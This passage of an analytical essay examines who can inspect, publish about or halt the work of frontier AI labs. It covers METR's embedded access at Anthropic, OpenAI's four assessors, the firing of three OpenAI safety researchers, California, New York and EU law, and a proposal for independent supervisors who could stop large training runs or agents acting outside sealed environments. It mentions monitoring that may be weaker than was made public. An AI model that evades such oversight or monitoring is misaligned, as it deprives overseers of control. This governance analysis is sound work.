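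METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn that the omitted evidence is worrying, but they can't judge how worrying. This is still much better than having only Anthropic's account, since Anthropic chose what the public would see.

### Reviewers inside the companies

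On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

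The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations are less likely than one to share a blind spot or become too friendly with the company. METR's access at Anthropic looks broader. An agreed scope is a problem if the trouble lies outside it, as it might have in May, when OpenAI's engineers saw the strange traffic without knowing what it meant. Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a warning about a model is much less useful after millions of people have started using the model. A lot will depend on how the companies use their powers to redact and delay. As a safeguard, reviewers could easily publish how many passages each company removed and how many days of delay it asked for.

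Rosenbacke and colleagues criticised the comparison with banks before the detailed terms came out. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor because it dislikes a finding. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. None of the announced terms lets METR or anyone else halt a release. Even a supervisor that has such powers may not use them. Switzerland's bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

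### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually know more than any visitor, so a company where they can object safely has a useful internal check. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

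The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to control how they are shared, but it can also use a rule against careless disclosure as a pretext to remove a critic. OpenAI chose METR as an assessor about five weeks later, which suggests that it didn't object to METR itself, though it may have wanted the contact to go through channels it controlled. Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the investigation, reached the verdict and carried out the penalty. Someone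 independent would need to read the messages and the investigation file.

Whoever is right, other employees who can't tell whether the three lost their jobs for leaking or for dissenting may say less to METR. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must say to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a breach of its own framework. This makes previously voluntary commitments enforceable, but the company still writes them and could respond by committing to less.

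The Act also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and doesn't require an outside audit either.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. An accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, calls for independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026. It can examine a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand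 that the company restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Who can see, publish or stop

*Who Can Say No?* separates the ability to check an AI system from the authority to stop it. It says that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish "but cannot stop anything". This fairly describes the position of METR at Anthropic and of OpenAI's four assessors. Employees, who see the most, are usually the least free to publish.

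Public authorities can sometimes overrule AI developers and governments that certify their own conduct. The European Commission can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, although it can't easily stop an American company from training one or using it internally. Judges can stop a government, as Judge Lin did in March, but only after someone brings a case.

The table shows who holds each of the four powers.

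| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Finds the facts | Applies the standard | Enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI for "all lawful uses" | Lawmakers, as the government's lawyers read them | The department | The department | Courts, if someone can sue |
| Supply chain designation | Congress | The department | The secretary, then judges | Courts |
| Developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
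| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Both | Both, separately | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Both, within the agreed scope | Both, separately | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's dismissals | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless a court reviews them |
| California's law | The developer, within state rules | Mostly the developer | State officials and courts | The state, through fines |
| EU law | The EU | The developer and the Commission | The Commission | The Commission, subject to EU courts |

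The embedded reviewers mainly change the second column. This is a real gain, but it is easy to lose because a company can decline to renew the agreement that grants it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to change the last column as well. They propose an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund, who could halt a short list of actions. These include starting a very large training run and letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which they disclose.)

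A mistaken stop could be very expensive and could make a careful company lose its lead. To limit this risk, the proposal would let the supervisor impose only a short emergency stop, which a separate body could extend and the company could quickly appeal. The power would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed up, so that no company bound itself alone. These safeguards are sensible, but a company facing an expensive stop could still withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and the proposal's proponents accept that lasting oversight will need laws.

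For now, the proposal is only that companies publish who can stop what, whether anyone ever has, how long each model took to build, and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A company could do this next week without slowing down. Accepting a supervisor with the power to stop its work would be harder, and financial commitments are adding to the difficulty. By one estimate, Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing deals in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large can't easily afford an idle month. But it also depends on investors and customers, who could make outside supervision a condition of their money while the company still needs it.
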